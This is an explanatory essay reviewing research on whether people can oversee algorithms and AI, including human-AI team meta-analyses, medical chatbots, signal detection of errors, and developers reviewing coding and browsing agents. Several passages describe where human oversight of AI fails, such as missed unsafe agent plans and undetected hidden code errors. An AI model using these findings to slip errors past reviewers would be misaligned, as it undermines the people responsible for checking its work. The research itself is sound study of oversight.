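A well-calibrated person can't rely on her confidence to decide when to overrule an algorithm, because her calibration holds over all her cases and may not hold in those where the two disagree. Suppose a doctor assigns a 95% probability of disease to each of 1,000 patients, and 950 of them have it. She is perfectly calibrated, but if the algorithm disagrees with her only about the other 50, she is wrong in every disagreement despite being 95% sure.

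The theorem's one exception is that it is always safe to follow a party that is both completely certain and calibrated. The algorithm can therefore normally decide while the person overrides only obvious mistakes, or the other way round. The arithmetic for reviewing a 98% accurate tool led to much the same advice, although real people are often certain and wrong.

This worst-case result covers fixed rules, yes-or-no answers and simple accuracy. It rules out a guarantee that holds in every setting, but it doesn't show that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues name two things that can make combining work: independent judgments, and data on how the person and the algorithm behave together. Usually a person sees the algorithm's output before deciding, which guarantees neither. Across 10 datasets, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that decisions were more accurate when an independent second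 person broke ties between the first person and the AI than when people saw the AI's advice. This was partly because people seldom gave up their own view for correct advice that contradicted it. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, tries to specify the joint behaviour directly by modelling how far the two parties' errors coincide and how well each one's confidence tracks its accuracy.

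Some human-AI teams do outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In a classroom experiment on ordering stock, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found that people with AI advice scored 0.534 on a standardised measure of profit, against 0.482 for the same AI alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing these judgments with an AI assistant generally outperformed both unassisted people and the assistant alone. Neither result conflicts with the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee of success.

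The theorem is useful to Green's argument because it shows what a guarantee requires. An agency needs data on the cases where its tool and its staff disagree. Without that data, it could know exactly how accurate and well calibrated both are and still not know whether combining them will help.

### When a score changes what people weigh

The formula counts right and wrong answers, which works well enough for a brain scan. Many official decisions have no right answer in that sense. A judge deciding on bail must weigh the risk of a new crime against the defendant's liberty, and a risk score estimates only the risk. Defenders of such scores usually argue that they give the judge a better estimate of the risk and leave the weighing to her.

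Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh risk against other considerations. They had 2,140 lay participants in the United States consider either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home improvement loans. Some participants saw a risk score and others didn't. Within each group, some estimated the risk, while others decided whether to detain or release the defendant, or whether to reject or approve the loan. Different people did the two tasks because asking for a risk estimate might itself make people think more about risk. Green and Chen then used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant to infer how risky that person had seemed to the people making the decision.

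In the loans setting, the score made participants' estimates better but their decisions slightly worse. The quality of the estimates rose from 0.75 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rejection rate barely moved, from 22.1% to 23.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance, even though the average estimate of the risk of default fell from 38.5% to 24.3% among participants who saw the score. The share of decisions that matched what later happened fell from 72.2% to 70.5%.

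According to the researchers, the score made people less willing to accept a given level of risk. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. In a simulation where the score improved people's risk estimates but did not change how they weighed risk, rejections fell from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the researchers added the change in how people weighed risk, rejections rose to 23.2%. The lost loans matter more than the small drop in accuracy, because such a programme is meant to help people whom banks consider too risky.

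The pretrial results were more mixed. The score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, so they became more lenient towards defendants who seemed safe and harsher towards those who seemed dangerous. Detention fell overall, and the share of decisions that matched later events rose from 56.7% to 58.4%. But in the simulation, this greater sensitivity widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Whether the score improved decisions therefore depends on how much one values prediction relative to equal treatment.

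Participants who had seen a score gave more weight to risk than those who hadn't, but they didn't seem to notice. They expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk.

The study's method of inferring perceived risk has a weakness. The people who estimated risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to follow the score closely, but the people who made decisions had no such bonus. If the deciders followed the score less closely, they would have seen more risk than the researchers assumed and looked more risk-averse than they were. This could explain part of the loans result. It doesn't easily explain why decisions got slightly worse, because following a useful score even a little should have improved them.

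The participants were also not officials, and their decisions didn't determine whether anyone was jailed or denied a loan. Green and Chen cite research in which judges and financial professionals showed many of the same biases as lay people. This makes a similar effect among officials plausible but doesn't establish its size. Green and Chen also don't know why the score had different effects in the two settings, so the effect of a score in a third setting would be hard to predict.

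There is some evidence that a score can change what working professionals pay attention to. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. That may be a sensible way to use a rough score. It could also mean that predicted risk counts for a lot in some families' cases and for almost nothing in others, without anyone at the agency choosing that policy.

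## Do people with an algorithm outperform either one alone?

On average, people who use AI do better than people who don't, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is stronger. The largest body of evidence for this comes from *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. Its October run covers 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images.

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as minutes, marks or percentages, so the researchers convert each result to Hedges' g. They divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores, and apply a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people working alone average 60 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 65, g is 0.5.

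Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Experiments without that measurement can show that AI helped people, but not whether the people added anything to the AI. The 54 experiments may also differ from the rest, so subtracting one figure from the other would not show how far AI alone outperforms people.

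The results vary widely. I², the share of the variation that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, was 92.9% for the first comparison and 93.8% for the second. The confidence intervals are fairly narrow because there are many experiments, but they describe only the average, and a particular office could get a very different result. Some experiments measured speed and others accuracy or creative quality, so the same g could matter a great deal in one and very little in another.

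AI agents did almost all the work of the review, from searching for papers to copying out the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different family of models checked another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions about which papers to include, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no such errors in 30 papers is reassuring, but the true rate could still be nearly one paper in ten, and the two families of models may make similar mistakes.

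The benefit over people alone may also be biased, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits. This can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Leaving out the outlying experiments reduced the benefit to 0.45 and the shortfall to 0.20, but neither changed direction.

The same researchers had already found this pattern in almost entirely different studies, which is a better reason to believe it. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an algorithm outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the person or the algorithm alone by 0.23. The two reviews share a statistical model, so a flaw in it could affect both.

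The older review is closer to Green's subject. About 85% of its results came from tasks in which people chose between set options, and most of the AI was not generative. The newer review leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it would have excluded an experiment on a tool like the PSA.

### When the AI is stronger

The 2024 average combines two opposite results. Where people alone outperformed the AI alone, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Agencies are usually in the second group, because they tend to consider a tool when it predicts better than their staff. Staff who use the tool will probably do much better than before, but still worse than the tool alone.

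The bird-classification experiment belongs to the first group, since people were better than the AI and the combination was better still. The same researchers used the same set-up for detecting fake hotel reviews, with an AI that was also 73% accurate. People got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation may also be that a more accurate tool is harder to improve on. When the person and the AI score similarly, the comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because researchers use the higher of two noisy scores as the standard to beat, and that score tends to be a little too high. This bias is unlikely to explain a shortfall as large as 0.54.

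In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, which is also how most courts and agencies use algorithms. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether this works better. In the 2026 review, experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons. But these experiments may differ from the others in several ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they tested, so the finding needs further testing.

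In another exploratory finding, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Experiments that rely on them may therefore understate how much trained officials would gain, although officials also start from a higher level of skill.

An agency may not know whether its staff or its tool performs better. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says many organisations struggle to tell which arrangement is best because they overestimate the systems they already have.

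### Medical advice from a chatbot

A tool can perform very well alone and still fail to help its users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each up to two descriptions of a medical problem that someone might face at home. The ten problems ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

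Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each problem, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

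Given the full descriptions, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without an LLM. That group did not differ significantly from the others in choosing the right action. The models therefore did not provide even augmentation, at least compared with people who had a search engine.

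In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more later.

The second loss came after the model gave its advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the unfiltered suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

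The models reached 94.9% with a complete description that doctors had helped to write. A real chatbot depends on what the patient thinks to mention, so patients who simply deferred to it would not get the same result, and some of the first loss is unavoidable. This doesn't explain the second loss, where the right condition had appeared in the conversation and the user left it out.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. In several cases, the models scored over 80% on corresponding questions from medical licensing exams while their users scored below 20%. When the researchers had an LLM play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its scores did not indicate which problems real people would find hard.

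The participants were not ill, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. Current models are much stronger and may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using those models would do better.

In an earlier trial, even doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had 50 American doctors work through difficult cases in late 2023. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors with only their usual resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated benefit of having GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that this interval excludes a large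 benefit but not a modest one. The review adds that nobody tested the proposed explanations for why doctors with GPT-4 did not score higher, such as poor prompts or doctors dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

GPT-4's score alone came from only three runs through the cases, and clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts. Goh and colleagues warn against taking that score as support for diagnosis without a doctor. The result also depended on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors from similar specialties, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on open-ended questions about managing a patient's care.

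### A combination that won

The classroom experiment on ordering stock by Baek and colleagues is one of the clearer cases of synergy. In it, 69 participants played an inventory game in which ordering too little lost sales and ordering too much added storage costs. Each player managed three products, with a different form of help for each. Every form of help included a standard ordering formula.

| Who decides | Average score |
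|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| LLM, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Person, after seeing both recommendations | 0.534 |
| LLM, with guidance from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |

The players improved on the LLM's recommendations by noticing things the LLM had not accounted for. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula still counted them as stock in transit. The LLM did not always detect this, so players ordered more than it recommended. In a game about blazers, they ordered less than the LLM recommended in summer and more as autumn approached.

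People working with an AI can score higher on average than either would alone, even if no individual outperforms both the AI and their own solo score. Suppose an AI scores 0.5, half the players would score 0.3 alone, and the other half would score 0.7. The players alone would average 0.5, the same as the AI. If the weaker players copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average rises to 0.6, but the weaker players have only matched the AI and the stronger ones have only matched what they would score alone.

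To rule this out, one would need to see the same person play the same game with and without the LLM, which is impossible once they know how demand turns out. Baek and colleagues therefore proved a lower bound that needs only two separate groups. They give each player without the LLM the better of that player's score and the LLM's. F_a(t) is the share of these adjusted scores at or below some level t, and F_b(t) is the share of LLM-assisted players at or below the same level. Then:

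share of people who gain ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t)

If 70% of the adjusted scores are at or below 0.5 but only 40% of assisted players score that low, at least 30% of people must do better with the LLM than either they or the LLM would do alone. The estimated minimum share ranged from 30% to 60% across the three games, but the average gain per person was clearly positive in only one.

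This experiment differed from the medical ones in several ways. The players and the LLM were about equally good alone, while GPT-4 alone did far better than the doctors. The players could see the sales and stock figures, so they didn't have to get the facts through a conversation. They could also adjust an order by a few units, whereas a judge who disagrees with a recommendation to detain someone often has to reject it outright. After every round, they saw the actual demand. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most. But the person's role clearly mattered, because the same LLM did worse when people only gave it occasional guidance than when they made the final decision.

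### Better decisions with fewer corrections

All these comparisons measure total performance. To find out whether people catch an AI's errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases the AI gets wrong. Two 2026 studies did this by giving people and AI the same questions.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions involving specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% of the test questions right, and the majority answer of a small group of lay people was right on 49.9%. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so someone who always knew which to follow could have reached roughly 78%.

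The researchers tried to get some of this gain by using the human answer when the AI was not confident enough. Their best rule scored 69.3%, an improvement of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions out of 952. The study was far too small to distinguish that from chance. The rule depended on the AI being less confident when it was wrong, but its confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

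*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study from an overlapping team. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks chosen because both people and AI make mistakes on them. The most common answer in groups of three people was right on 62.5% of 3,957 questions, and Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. The people were right on 12.7% of questions where Sonnet was wrong, so there was more to gain from combining their answers than in the earlier study. But across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rule for choosing between the human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points below the better source.

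The researchers also showed people help from an AI before they answered. In one version, Google's Gemini split each question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. The table converts the published percentages to approximate numbers of correct answers per 1,000 questions.

| | People alone | People with Gemini's help |
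|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 634 questions Gemini got right | 493 | 565 |
| Right answers on the 366 questions Gemini got wrong | 132 | 80 |
| All right answers | 625 | 645 |

People gained 72 right answers where Gemini was right and lost 52 where it was wrong. In the earlier formula, retention rose from about 78% to 89% and correction fell from 36% to 22%. Their total number of right answers was slightly higher than Gemini's 634.

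This result separates Green's two claims, because decisions improved even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors. Synergy therefore doesn't prove that human oversight works, and an agency that measures only joint performance won't notice if oversight gets worse.

The errors that people stopped catching may also be the ones that matter most. In one task, people judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe to carry out. Alone, they correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 84.9% with Gemini's help and 81.2% with a list of possible answers from Sonnet. They became more accurate on the safe plans, but that matters less if the reviewer is there to stop unsafe ones.

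Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so the help may not be the only cause of the drop. They also compared people's answers with the answers each model gave when working alone, which did not always match what it had shown people. On two sets of questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping people, so their help may have been worse than the answers they gave alone.

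The earlier study by Xu and colleagues provides partial support. When people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong. The second increase could easily be chance, so the help had no clear effect on how often people corrected the AI's errors.

Offering alternatives to the AI's first choice did not solve the problem. Sonnet listed up to three answers in random order, without marking its first choice. When that choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% on a set about values. Gemini's method was meant to focus people's effort on the parts where its confidence was low, but on one set of factual questions it filled in 96% of the parts itself, which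 left people mostly reviewing its answers.

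## Can people recognise and correct an algorithm's errors?

A human-AI team's performance can improve while the person catches fewer of the AI's errors, as happened when people answered questions with Gemini's help. Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as a separate aim of oversight and say it depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. For example, a doctor might miss a wrong diagnosis, or sense that it is wrong without knowing the right one.

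The correction rate alone is a poor measure of whether people can recognise an algorithm's errors. If every case is a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who reverses every output has a correction rate of 100%. Judging whether she can recognise errors also requires knowing how often she rejects correct outputs.

### Sensitivity and readiness to object

A correction rate mixes together how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily she objects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Suppose each output leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than right ones, but some errors look fine and some right answers look odd. She objects whenever her suspicion passes a certain threshold.

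Her sensitivity is how well her suspicion separates wrong outputs from right ones. Her readiness to object depends on where she sets the threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 rejects right and wrong outputs equally often, so her objections give no information about which outputs are wrong. The formula assumes that a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, which is only roughly true of people.

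The invented benefits officer rejects 30% of her tool's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. Suppose her manager tells her to be more sceptical, and she starts to reject 15% of the right answers. If her sensitivity stays the same, she will now reject about 53% of the wrong ones. The last column shows what would happen if she instead became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

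| Per 1,000 cases, with a 90% accurate tool | As before | More sceptical | More sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 100 | 30 | 53 | 64 |
| Right answers rejected, of 900 | 45 | 135 | 45 |
| Joint accuracy | 88.5% | 81.8% | 91.9% |

The sceptical officer catches 23 more errors but also wrongly overrides 90 more correct answers. If she were tested only on wrong answers, her scepticism would look like a success. It is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least about four times as bad as overriding a correct answer.

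Telling her to be sceptical moves her threshold but doesn't give her any new information about which outputs are wrong. Her sensitivity would also rise only if the instruction prompted her to open the file and look for that information.

### Wrong marks in plain view

People can fail to correct an error even when recognising it takes almost no skill. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list that labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and a mark of 5 out of 10 for the exercise. They randomly assigned each teacher to read that either a colleague or an AI grading system had given the mark.

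The mark of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22%. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%, so the 22% figure depends partly on the adjustment.

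When the mark was too lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points with the colleague's label and 1.8 with the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of the AI label as large as in the harsh case. However, when the researchers analysed both cases together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

The wrong mark itself affected the teachers' grading more than the label saying who had given it. Whichever label it carried, the teachers' marks were still off by roughly half to two-thirds of the original error. Some teachers may have departed from the checklist deliberately rather than missed the error, because several commented that they take illness, learning difficulties or a student's home life into account when grading.

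The experiment can't measure sensitivity because no teacher saw a correct mark. It does suggest that how readily people object to an output can depend on its source and the direction of its error. In this case, the pattern disadvantaged the students who deserved a better mark.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the result in the harsh case mostly to teachers seeing the AI as capable and responsible. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers answered the questions about the grader after giving their mark, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases.

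A reviewer's threshold can also differ between groups of people. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can itself introduce bias, and cite early experiments on risk scores that Green and Chen published in 2019. The participants, lay people working online, were poor at judging the accuracy of the score and of their own predictions. Using the score also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. If a reviewer is more willing to raise a low score for one group than for another, people with identical scores get different treatment, even if she is equally good at spotting errors in both groups.

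### When a tool gets worse

The teachers judged a single mark, but an overseer who uses the same tool every day must also notice when it stops working properly. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial from the journal *npj Digital Medicine* that tested this. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

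The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% because the AI got worse, and the drop does not show that they became worse at spotting errors. At the start, the AI was right 90% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by accepting all its answers. In the last block, every answer from the AI was wrong, so their accuracy equalled their correction rate. A correction rate of 58% is far higher than the benefits officer's 30%, though still low for people whose tool was always wrong.

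The physicians often corrected individual answers without recognising that the tool itself had failed. Missing the tool's failure may matter more in practice than missing a single wrong answer, because a physician who thinks she has met a few odd cases will keep using the system when she could have reported it and protected other patients.

The trial was a laboratory exercise on one diagnostic skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The algorithm's failure was also much more abrupt than most real failures, so it should have been easier to notice than a slow decline. But in the last block the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which may have made the individual cases unusually hard.

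### Checking the work of an agent

AI agents are harder to oversee for a different reason. An agent plans a task and carries out many steps itself, such as editing files, running code or browsing websites. The user usually gets a finished result with a long record of how the agent produced it. An error at any step can spoil the result, and few people want to read the whole record.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They restricted what it could touch, for instance by listing things it must never delete. They drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and relied mostly on reviewing the finished code.

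Reviewing someone else's code is slow, and the developer may have to reread everything each time the agent fixes one thing. The developers therefore took shortcuts. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they often just trusted the agent. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and released it because the lines "looked legit".

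Another developer gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers. Comparing answers is a useful check, but much less so if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

These shortcuts are sensible when little is at stake, and some developers read every line of code that other systems depended on. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in mid-2025, so the habits may not be typical of developers today. Interviews also can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

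*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) more directly tested the habit of trusting passed checks. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of the Python programming language completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the checks that came with the task, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two it was wrong but passed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

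Participants readily spotted the errors that the checks exposed, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors (39%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Tasks with a hidden error, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the error | 35 |
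| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors without this kind of targeted check.

The largest loss came between the first two stages. In one task, the agent's code for keeping a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the task's example nor testing a cancelled charge would have revealed the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown at once that the balance was not zero. In 23 of the 71 attempts at tasks with a hidden error, participants ran only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own work, rather than working out what might be wrong and testing for it.

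Participants who missed the error were usually confident in their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such tasks. The time they spent was a better clue to whether they had caught the error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of that difference must be the time it took to make the fix. Successful participants also spent more of their time not typing, presumably reading or thinking. An agency that tracks its reviewers' clicks and typing could easily mistake this careful work for idleness.

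The 39% figure depends on which errors the researchers chose. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of hidden errors could have produced a much better or worse result.

It can be hard even to say what counts as an error when an agent browses the web. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

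Ticket prices also varied by day, and the participants who noticed this wanted to handle it differently. One might use the average price and another the weekend price. In signal detection, each output counts as simply right or wrong, but an agent makes many small choices that are right for one user and wrong for another, and a reviewer can object to a choice only if she knows the agent made it.

### Explanations and clearer displays

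An explanation helps a reviewer recognise errors only if it looks different when the output is wrong. If it is equally convincing either way, it may just make her less willing to object. Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately biased a diagnostic AI and had hundreds of clinicians use it to work out why patients had acute breathing problems. The biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and showing them explanations did not prevent the drop.

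Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem in a second study of 12 people, who judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers compared three ways of summarising the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a written answer with links to the evidence, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, along with the agent's assumptions. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

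| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly, of 23 | Right answers judged correctly, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 | 11 |
| Linked text | 12 | 10 |
| Checklist | 15 | 12 |

With linked text, participants caught more wrong answers than with the flowchart but also doubted one more right answer. A lower threshold for objecting would produce this pattern. With the checklist, they did better on both, which suggests higher sensitivity. A plausible reason is that the checklist told participants about assumptions they might not otherwise have known about, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

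These counts are too small to prove any of this, and the three summaries came with different tasks. The checklist also took longer, averaging about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the others.

The researchers then built a new interface around the checklist and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display (g = −0.65), but their accuracy was not meaningfully better (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). A study this small could fail to detect a real improvement in accuracy, but an agency would not want faster, more confident reviews if reviewers still missed the errors.

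### Training and scepticism

Hospitals are preparing clinicians to review AI output, but AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers. Training is an obvious remedy, but the evidence on short courses is discouraging. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module based on the grading experiment, cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance.

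The module also cites a study by Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter in which people's attitudes towards AI predicted how many errors they missed better than any demographic factor did. Sceptics caught more errors. They may have looked more carefully, but they would also have caught more errors if they simply rejected more outputs, right or wrong. We would need to know how many correct outputs they rejected to tell which explanation holds. Even if naturally sceptical people are better reviewers, telling others to be sceptical may not improve their reviewing.

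Knowing the subject seems to help people correct an algorithm's errors more than knowing the technology does. In the coding experiment, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, whereas experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These percentages are rough because only seven participants were advanced and only six were beginners. In the grading experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were confident with technology and no clear effect on the others, although the difference between the two groups was uncertain. An agency choosing reviewers should probably look for people who could do the task themselves, and not assume that enthusiastic users of AI will be good at checking it.

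### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another common proposal is to make people form their own view before they see the algorithm's answer. This is a type of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think about the problem instead of just accepting advice. The reasoning is that someone who has already committed to an answer will notice when the algorithm disagrees. Dissanayake and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 and 2025 in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI.

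The heart-sound trial conflicts with this. According to Neely, physicians who formed a view first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong and one would most expect independent judgment to help, they did worse, at 52% against 65%.

The mismatched sounds and visual cues may have misled physicians before they saw the AI's answer, and committing to a view may have made them slower to reconsider. With only 48 physicians in the trial, chance may also account for some of the 13-point difference. The result makes cognitive forcing hard to recommend without testing it on the task in question, though it doesn't invalidate the earlier findings.

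A reviewer who decides before seeing the algorithm's advice can then tell whether she and the algorithm disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Efforts to reduce over-reliance can also make people reject more good advice, so a drop in over-reliance does not prove that they have become better at recognising errors.

### Learning from outcomes

People might learn to recognise errors if they found out afterwards which outputs were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of this in the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 of the studies told participants the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

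People working with AI scored slightly above the better of the person and the AI alone in studies with feedback (g = 0.12) and below it in studies without feedback (g = −0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI clearly scored below the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive but uncertain (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Perhaps explanations are useful only after feedback has taught people to recognise bad ones.

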